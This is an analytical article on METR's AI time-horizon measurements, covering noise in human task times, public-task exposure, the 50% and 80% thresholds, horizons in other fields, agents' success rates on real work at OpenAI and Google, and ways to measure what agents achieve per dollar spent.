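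These errors also bias the results. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for too many hours. This mainly raises the 50% horizons of the best models. The 80% horizons tend to be too low, because they are sensitive to long tasks recorded as short.

METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. For the second correction, METR added extra random noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

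In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, doubling times barely changed, but a shared error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The reanalysis also covered failed attempts and tasks that no person completed.

METR leaves out failed human attempts. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them, so it isn't clear that the published horizons are too long by METR's own definition of task length.

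### Public tasks

The instructions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 are public, including all five RE-Bench problems, so a model could have been trained on them. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, sometimes upwards. Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR traced almost all of this drop to RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. RE-Bench tests optimisation, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation in general. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. This seems the most likely explanation, because these RE-Bench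 problems are among only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin found wider exposure in the original suite. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. METR's private-only test appears to exclude only tasks METR has listed publicly, so it could still include tasks whose answers are elsewhere online. It also can't detect training on similar problems. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and many of the mid-length tasks are hacking contests or machine learning engineering, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train for anyway.

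METR's results for Opus 4.6 show how far one model can move while its answers stay the same:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
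| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Every 50% figure is within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but all the alternatives to the 12-hour estimate are lower. That estimate is probably too high unless failed human attempts are counted.

### The people behind the human times

Random errors in the timings partly cancel over many tasks, but a bias in the choice of people to time would not. Witkin calculates that METR had only about three successful timings per HCAST task, many from the same people. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Witkin argues that most people would have earned more by working slowly, because only the fastest person on a task got the bonus for speed.

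He also points to METR's own evidence that the contractors were slow. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On a few real problems from METR's code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

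METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but it accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges on its time horizons page that the human times are probably longer than an expert would need. Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He writes that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that applying one convention consistently mattered most.

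A factor of 1.25 is small next to the maintainers' factor of 5 to 18, but METR has a better answer: it defines the hours as those a skilled newcomer would need. Witkin's evidence about maintainers therefore shows only that the horizons are wrong if read as an experienced employee's hours. His point about pay is harder to settle, because the same pay scheme led people to abandon hard tasks, which biases the task lengths in the opposite direction.

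People's motivation matters much more if the horizon depends on how often they succeed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success rate crosses that of humans. This method can produce the absurd figure in the title because METR's contractors often failed at long tasks. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. METR's definition is less sensitive to motivation because it uses only the times of people who succeeded.

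Witkin also objects, correctly, that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times. He expects that uncertainty to be enormous. ErnestScribbler's 14% figure suggests that variation between people would widen the intervals only modestly, but resampling METR's contractors cannot show how a different group would have performed.

### The 50% threshold and the missing 99%

Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 in response to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached about 16 hours on METR's chart. He called the 50% success threshold arbitrary and argued that a chart with such a low bar doesn't address reliability, the main weakness of generative AI. He also argued that METR's suite still had plenty of room if one demanded 80% success, and even more at 95%, in reply to commentators who worried that the model had "broken" the chart by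 solving nearly all the tasks.

METR publishes the 80% horizon partly as a check on this. The trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. That is an extrapolation, and Marcus is right that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Kwa agrees that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can hand all shorter tasks to AI, since some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

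One reason to measure at 50% is that it is the middle of the curve, where different fitting methods agree best. For Opus 4.6, their estimates differed by a factor of 1.5 at 50% and a factor of 2 at 80%. The 80% threshold matters more to users, but METR can measure it less well.

The method breaks down at a 99% success rate. Kwa estimates that a suite would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than version 1.1 has in total. It would need that many because a model with a true success rate of 99% has a 74% chance of completing 30 tasks without a failure, and a clean record on so few would do little to show whether its true rate was 99% or 95%. With 300 tasks, the chance of a clean record falls to about 5%. The tasks also have to differ, or the suite may contain none of the kind that the model would fail in actual use.

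Measuring a 99% horizon also requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken or unfair. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Few tests have so few errors. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly couldn't score much above 93%.

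### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a 21,600-fold increase, or about 14.4 doublings in seven years. If only the 12-hour figure is wrong, by a factor of 2.3, the error adds or removes 1.2 doublings and changes the average doubling time by less than 10%. Kwa similarly says it hardly matters to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

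For the same reason, an error in the level has a limited effect on forecasts. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than expected. That is a delay of 23 months if horizons double every seven months, and 12 months if they double every 3.6 months.

Errors in individual horizons matter more when a growth rate covers a short period. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. An error by a factor of 2.3 in either figure could eliminate the increase or more than double it. METR's estimates for the two models share many errors because they come from the same tasks, but Lee still concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. The November 2026 update is better evidence of faster growth because it uses harder tasks and covers a longer series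 of models.

An error that grows with task length could distort even the long trend. Witkin expects such an error because specialists would save little time on a one-minute task but perhaps a lot on a ten-hour task. If specialists were no faster than METR's contractors on four-minute tasks (GPT-4's time horizon) but five times faster on 12-hour tasks (Opus 4.6's), the increase in time horizon between the two models would shrink from 180-fold to 36-fold. The doubling time would lengthen from 4.7 to 6.8 months. This would be a large correction, but growth would still be exponential and fast.

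Kwa thinks such an error would hardly change the long-run doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. He also passes on his colleague Tom Cunningham's worry that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

In the comments on his article in Transformer, Witkin went further, saying that the chart should not change anyone's views except to confirm that AI is improving at software engineering. He also discounted similar trends on other tests, many of which rely on guesses of how long the tasks take humans, and all of which, he says, AI companies train for. That is a good reason not to treat those tests as independent confirmation. But dismissing METR's trend entirely would be justified only if its errors were far larger than any found so far. An error that depends on task length would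 have to be about 150-fold to remove half of the 14.4 doublings.

The past growth rate is also much more certain than any forecast based on it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trend shapes to the version 1.1 data, and they fit about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Kwa cites the AI Futures timelines model, in which each doubling can be easier or harder than the last. Changing the one number that controls this moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

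### A checklist for reading a published horizon

1. Find out which version of the task suite produced the figure, and compare it only with horizons from the same version.
2. Read the confidence interval before the estimate. If the upper end is several times the estimate, the suite is running out of tasks that the model fails.
3. Count the tasks near the claimed length and ask how many of them people actually completed under timed conditions. In version 1.1, that was five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.
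4. Look for a plot of success rates against task length, as Fithian recommends, and check that the curve follows the points. Failures at the short end are a warning that the 50% horizon may be too long.
5. Ask for the result on private tasks only.
6. Ignore small gaps. Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.
7. Treat an 80% horizon as uncertain by at least a factor of two, and disregard a 99% horizon that someone has calculated from the 50% and 80% figures.
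8. For a doubling time, check the first and last dates and the number of models between them. A rate based on two recent releases is mostly noise.

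## What a time horizon says about work outside the test

Even a precisely measured time horizon describes only tasks like those in the suite, which are mostly software tasks. Using it to predict what AI can do elsewhere assumes that longer tasks are also harder for AI in other kinds of work, and that a real job is about as hard for AI as a test task that takes people the same time. METR has found decent evidence for the first assumption in several other fields, but real jobs seem to be a good deal harder for AI than test tasks of the same length.

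### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimates horizons from nine existing tests. METR chose tests where it could estimate how long the tasks take people and where many leading models had public scores. It fitted its usual logistic curve, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

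The usual method needs a result for every task, but most public scores are a single percentage for the whole test. For these tests, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own suite, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. (METR gives this slope as *β* = 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, which is about 0.87 in the formula used earlier.) It then found the horizon at which the average predicted success rate across the test's tasks equals the model's score. If half of a test's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40, a score of 50% gives a horizon of 20 minutes.

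On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full calculation, and usually within 25%. It is less accurate when the assumed slope is wrong and the score is far from 50%. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, success falls much more steeply as tasks get longer than it does on METR's suite. The shortcut therefore made o4-mini's horizon look much longer than other models' when it was only somewhat longer.

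| Kind of work | Tests | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Records of Tesla's self-driving software | Different method | About 20 months |
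| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Growth rates are more similar across fields than the horizons themselves. Computer use improved about as quickly as software and mathematics but was roughly two years behind, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. At that ratio, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use. OSWorld reports that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, so clumsy tools might explain some of the gap. METR doubts that they explain all of it, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of an image.

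The human times in this study are rougher than those in METR's own suite. Kwa timed himself on the MATH problems. For the Mock AIME, he estimated how long each question should take, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of human demonstrations by 0.72, because people had succeeded at only 72% of the tasks. The times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, whereas METR's own suite uses skilled newcomers. Times in different rows of the table are therefore not quite comparable.

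METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its choice of fields was narrow. Apart from driving, it looked only at tests, and people build tests from tasks that are easy to run and score, which developers can also easily train models on. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in any of these tests. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model therefore has no single time horizon, and any published figure should be accompanied by a description of the kind of work it covers.

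### When length does not predict failure

Longer tasks are probably harder because they have more steps that can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. METR suggests this explanation and notes that Toby Ord made the same observation. Ord says it implies an exponential curve, not the logistic one that METR fits. If this explanation is right, human time should stop being a good measure of difficulty wherever a task can get longer without gaining steps.

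For video, for example, a time horizon is a poor measure of ability, because questions about long videos are often no more complicated than questions about short ones. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the weak effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which come with labels for the relevant parts of each video. Success fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the true effect could have been zero. Video length is also a poor guide to how long a person would take, since a person can skip through the video.

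On SWE-Lancer, a test made of freelance software jobs with real prices, o1's success had no significant correlation with price either, though one might expect expensive jobs to be harder. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble those in tests where human time does predict success. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" in dollars and would instead report the share of the money earned or of the jobs completed.

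To decide whether a horizon is worth calculating, METR checks how strongly task length predicts failure. It leaves a test out of its main analysis if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. This check is worth running before proposing a horizon for a new field. Its result can change over time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, task length predicted GPT-4 Turbo's failures but barely predicted those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

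*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a more basic objection. It questions whether hours can serve as a common unit for tasks that are difficult in different ways. Shovelling a canal across Mexico takes physical effort, factoring a huge number takes computation, ending a war takes persuasion, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes insight. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but the essay argues that it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. It also points out that nobody describes the difference between Isaac Newton and other people as a difference in time horizon.

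Commenters gave two good replies. The first is that AI systems may have different bottlenecks from people, so a measure that doesn't rank people could still rank models. The second is that METR's trend is an observed regularity, like the scaling laws that relate a model's prediction error to the computation used in training. Such a regularity can be useful before anyone can explain why it holds.

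Both sides are partly right. Time horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 100 between software and computer use, so an hour of one kind of work is not as hard for AI as an hour of another. But within software, task length does separate what models can do from what they can't. That is enough to track progress in software, but not to predict when an AI could make discoveries like Shannon's, which is the kind of forecast the essay mainly objects to.

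Another commenter suggested that difficulty depends on the whole series of mental steps in a solution, and that human time is just the simplest measure of it. The same contest problem can be easy for someone who knows the right technique and nearly impossible for someone who doesn't. One practical response is to record several features of each task besides its length, such as how clear the goal is, whether mistakes are reversible and whether the solver can check the result.

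### Why jobs are harder than tests

Kwa and colleagues recorded such features for the longer tasks in their original suite. They gave each task a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with one point for each of 16 properties common in real work, such as an environment that changes during the task. The average score was about 3, and no task scored above 8. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Their success rates improved at a similar pace on both, so messiness seems to lower the horizon more than it slows the trend. This result may not hold for work messier than anything in the suite.

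The paper also lists differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks are connected to each other, involve other people and have shifting goals.

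Automatic scoring probably matters most, because it affects which tasks get into a test at all. To write the scoring program, someone has to know exactly what counts as a solution. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that problems with such clear criteria tend to be easier than problems where working out the goal is part of the job, though some famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions. Developers can also train models directly on anything a program can score, so models may be unusually good at the tasks that are easy to test.

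A program can also accept work that a colleague would send back. In August 2025 METR reported an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found that the projects could not use any of the passing code unchanged. It had problems such as missing tests and poor documentation or formatting. These are often quick to fix, so the model had still saved some work. But a success rate based on automatic tests would have counted several unfinished jobs as finished.

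In METR's November 2026 update, models did poorly at two kinds of judgment task: designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. The results suggest that newer models still have this weakness in some areas, but two kinds of task are too few to show how far models' judgment generally lags behind their software skills.

Employees also have context about their work. The maintainers of METR's code had such context and worked 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors. Employers usually measure a job's length by the time a current employee needs, and a task that METR would count as 10 hours long might take that employee one or two. An agent could therefore be as capable as its horizon suggests and still disappoint an employer.

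### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how their agents do on real work, because their own researchers use them all day. OpenAI first published success rates by task length in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long OpenAI estimated they would take a person, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

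OpenAI's follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the rates already mentioned for work that agents completed on their own. Success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours grew even faster. The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length:

| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
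| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar and cover broad categories from August to October. The rates for technical questions and environments come from ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates for monitoring a run and writing serving code differ by a factor of three, even though the same agents do both at a computer in the same company. Two companies with the same agents and the same typical task length could therefore have very different results if they do different kinds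 of work.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's horizons badly mislead people about real work. He uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates the equivalent horizons on METR's test at roughly six hours (41 times as long) and nine hours (33 times as long). He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

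Naam estimated those six and nine hours from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using four hours instead, the gap is about 15-fold at OpenAI and 27-fold at Google, though the company data come from newer models that would probably score higher. The gap is large whether one uses his estimates or METR's figure.

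### Testing the comparison

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check using the curve that METR uses. If the typical task in each group lies at the geometric midpoint of its range (2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer one), the two success rates are enough to calculate both the horizon and the slope.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
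| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope *β* | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says, and its October value agrees with his, although he used more data and made adjustments. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months METR reports for its tests, but still fast. Naam's conclusion that real progress is "much, much slower" depends heavily on using the 80% horizon, which is less reliable here than the 50% horizon because both success rates in the calculation are below 50%.

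The gap in level is also smaller at 50%. METR's longest horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, and context could account for all of that gap. If employees are 5 to 18 times faster than METR's newcomers, a 27-hour task on METR's scale would take an employee 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. The factor of 5 to 18 comes from only a few problems in METR's own code, so this doesn't prove that context explains the gap. The comparison also holds only if OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers.

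The weakest point in the comparison is the task lengths, which OpenAI estimated without timing anyone doing the tasks. If the tasks would consistently take people twice as long as OpenAI estimated, its horizons would double. The classifier that judges success can also be wrong. TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix, so the true success rates may be lower than the published ones.

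Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, whereas the tasks in METR's suite are fixed. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could come from changes in that choice, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if a group of tasks consisted only of monitoring, with 79% success, and serving code, with 25%, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 60% would raise overall success from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. That increase is almost as large as the whole gain from March to October.

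Delegation can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because tasks of the same length can still become harder in other ways. Delegation seems unlikely to explain the entire rise, but nobody can separate the two effects from the published rates. To do so, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

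Ambiguous requests have a particularly strong effect on the 80% horizon. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish requests that have several reasonable meanings from requests that lack information the agent needs. METR largely removes the second problem from its suite by having people complete each task first. Researchers giving instructions in the middle of a working day don't do that. If some requests are impossible to complete as written, an agent with a true 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 would appear to have these horizons:

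| Share of impossible requests | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 108 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 10% | 96 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | None |

If one request in ten is impossible, the 80% horizon halves and the 50% horizon falls by a fifth. If one in five is impossible, agents can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and he says his overall conclusions don't depend much on the size of the correction. But the table shows why a short 80% horizon at work is weak evidence that agents are unreliable when instructions are clear.

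An employer can't dismiss failures on unclear requests, however, because a good employee would notice the problem and ask. Pu and colleagues tested this skill by removing pieces of information from 285 long tasks and letting agents question a simulated user. They ran agents on each altered task to check whether the missing piece mattered. The leading models varied widely in how well they recovered. Some asked poor questions, asked too many or misunderstood the answers. An agent could score lower for asking a sensible question if the rate counts only work done without human help.

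Agents can also be very useful even if they often fail without help. In a small survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time on three-hour tasks can still save hours if its failures are easy to spot and it can try again.

Someone who needs a horizon for a particular workplace should therefore measure it there. The most useful sample would be a random selection of all the work that comes up, including tasks nobody would currently give to an agent. Employees should estimate each task's length before an agent attempts it, and time themselves on some to check the estimates. People should grade the results by whether they would accept the work from a colleague, and count unclear requests separately. A few dozen tasks would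 be enough for a rough 50% horizon, but not for an 80% one.

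## Including the budget: what an agent achieves for the money

An employer testing agents on real work also needs to know what each success costs, which neither a success rate nor a time horizon measures. On many tasks, this cost can't be given as a single figure, because agents keep performing better as they spend more.

### Scores that rise with the budget

McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and added AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and got credit if any of them was right. This table compares the budgets typical of published results with the largest ones the researchers tried:

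| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

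TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro look insensitive to budget mainly because their usual budgets were already large, and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from one million tokens instead, and reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between one million and ten million tokens. HealthBench is insensitive to budget, since its scores hardly changed with more than 600 times the usual amount.

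AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to an agent's score on its cybersecurity tasks. If a doubling adds five points, going from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times the tokens, and going from 60% to 80% takes 16 times as many again. On a chart with a logarithmic spending axis, this looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI introduced its o1 model with charts of this kind, which make it easy to miss that costs rise exponentially.

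Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved more tasks than older models on all six benchmarks compared, and on five they were more consistent on tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A test with a small fixed budget therefore tends to underestimate newer models more than older ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

An agent's score also depends on how it divides its budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 42% of questions on average, while ten short attempts with the same total number of tokens solved 61%, counting a question as solved if any attempt got it right. On FrontierMath the gain was under three points, and three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split. Resubmitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was correct, but 9 when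 they did not. Someone without an answer key would therefore get less out of these budgets than the scores suggest, though programmers can often check their answers by running tests.

### Four measures from two curves

As before, *s*(*x*) is the score after spending *x*, here in dollars. One can draw this curve for an agent and another for a person doing the same work. *x* should include every cost, so for an agent that runs experiments, it covers the computing for those experiments as well as the model's tokens.

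At present the agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, while the person's starts lower and keeps rising. METR explains this with a model of apple picking, in which the apples are possible improvements and the agent can reach only some kinds. It picks those quickly and cheaply, but running it a second time doesn't double the harvest because they are already gone.

The two curves give several measures:

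- The score at a fixed budget is *s*(*x*) for a chosen *x*. Most published benchmark scores are of this kind.
- The cost to reach a fixed score is the smallest *x* at which *s*(*x*) reaches a chosen target.
- The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by its success rate.
- The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. METR (2026) introduced it in July for optimisation problems, where the score is a continuous quantity such as speed.

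As an invented example, suppose two agents and an engineer each try to make the same program faster. These are their average speedups:

| Spending | Agent A | Agent B | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3% | 1.5% | 1% |
| $2,000 | 3.5% | 3% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 3.5% | 5% | 4% |
| $6,000 | 3.5% | 6% | 6% |
| $8,000 | 3.5% | 6% | 8% |

On a budget of $1,000, Agent A achieves an average speedup of 3%, compared with 1.5% for Agent B. Agent B needs $2,000 to reach 3%, but at $4,000 it would outperform Agent A.

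But averages don't show how much the runs vary. Suppose the customer needs at least 3%, and only 40% of Agent A's $1,000 runs reach that, compared with 90% of Agent B's $2,000 runs. Agent A's cost per success is $1,000 / 0.4 = $2,500, and Agent B's is $2,000 / 0.9, or about $2,200. Agent B also has the longer expenditure horizon, because the engineer catches up with Agent A at $3,500 (3.5%) and with Agent B at $6,000 (6%).

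A company might still prefer Agent A. METR also describes the cost saving, the largest gap between what a person would have charged for the agent's result and what the agent spent. Agent A saves $2,000 by doing $3,000 worth of engineering for $1,000, while Agent B never saves more than $1,000. If the engineer can still get 1% per $1,000 after Agent A has made the easy gains, the company should spend $1,000 on Agent A and then hand over to the engineer. METR considers the saving somewhat closer to economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

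### Paying for retries

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the cost per success from repeated attempts. If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*R* attempts and costs *C*/*R* on average. The cost is infinite if the agent never succeeds (*R* = 0).

Cost per success has to be calculated separately for each problem. Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt, always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate gives $2 per success, but the true cost is $1 on half the problems and infinite on the others. METR's results for GPT-5 partly fit this pattern, since the model failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

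Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by using either the model or a human expert for each problem, whichever is cheaper, and averaging the costs. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B available, a question from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest cost $15.33 on average. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it cost $2.03. Reasoning models such as o3-mini were more expensive per token, but the expert was needed less often, so per-token prices alone would not show this saving.

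Retrying also requires a way to recognise a correct result. A program can often check code at almost no cost. If checking each $2 attempt takes $20 of a person's time and half the attempts fail, the cost per success rises from $4 to $44.

### Cheaper scores and dearer records

The cost to reach a fixed score is the right measure for claims that AI is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no decline. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the paper attributes a factor of about three per year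 to better algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both trends can occur together. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Some of the improvement in benchmark scores comes from spending more to run the tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the models with the best score for their price, scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven record-setting models, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

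### The NanoGPT experiment

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 successive records. In April, METR (2026) had explained that such contests are useful because the work resembles real AI research, agents can compete under similar conditions, and the long history of records gives a rough idea of what progress costs people.

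To estimate that cost, METR interviewed two contributors who held 25 of the records between them. They reported about 142 hours of work on six records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussions for all the records and estimate the hours behind each. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the six interview records was 37% below what the contributors reported. METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58 to match, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 per 1% speedup.

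This figure is very rough. The correction factor has a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone gives a range of about $1,600 to $3,900. The model's estimates also matched the interviews poorly for individual records. For example, it estimated about 7 hours for a record that had taken its contributor 40.

The true cost is probably higher than $2,500, because METR left out the research papers behind some ideas and the time of people who tried and failed to set a record. It also left out general thinking and discussion, which one contributor put at about 500 hours in METR's interview notes, though METR's main text describes it as several days. Spread over that person's 18 records, 500 hours would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported. Computing would add less than a tenth to the cost of their labour, as each contributor spent $3,000 to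 $4,000 on GPUs across all their records.

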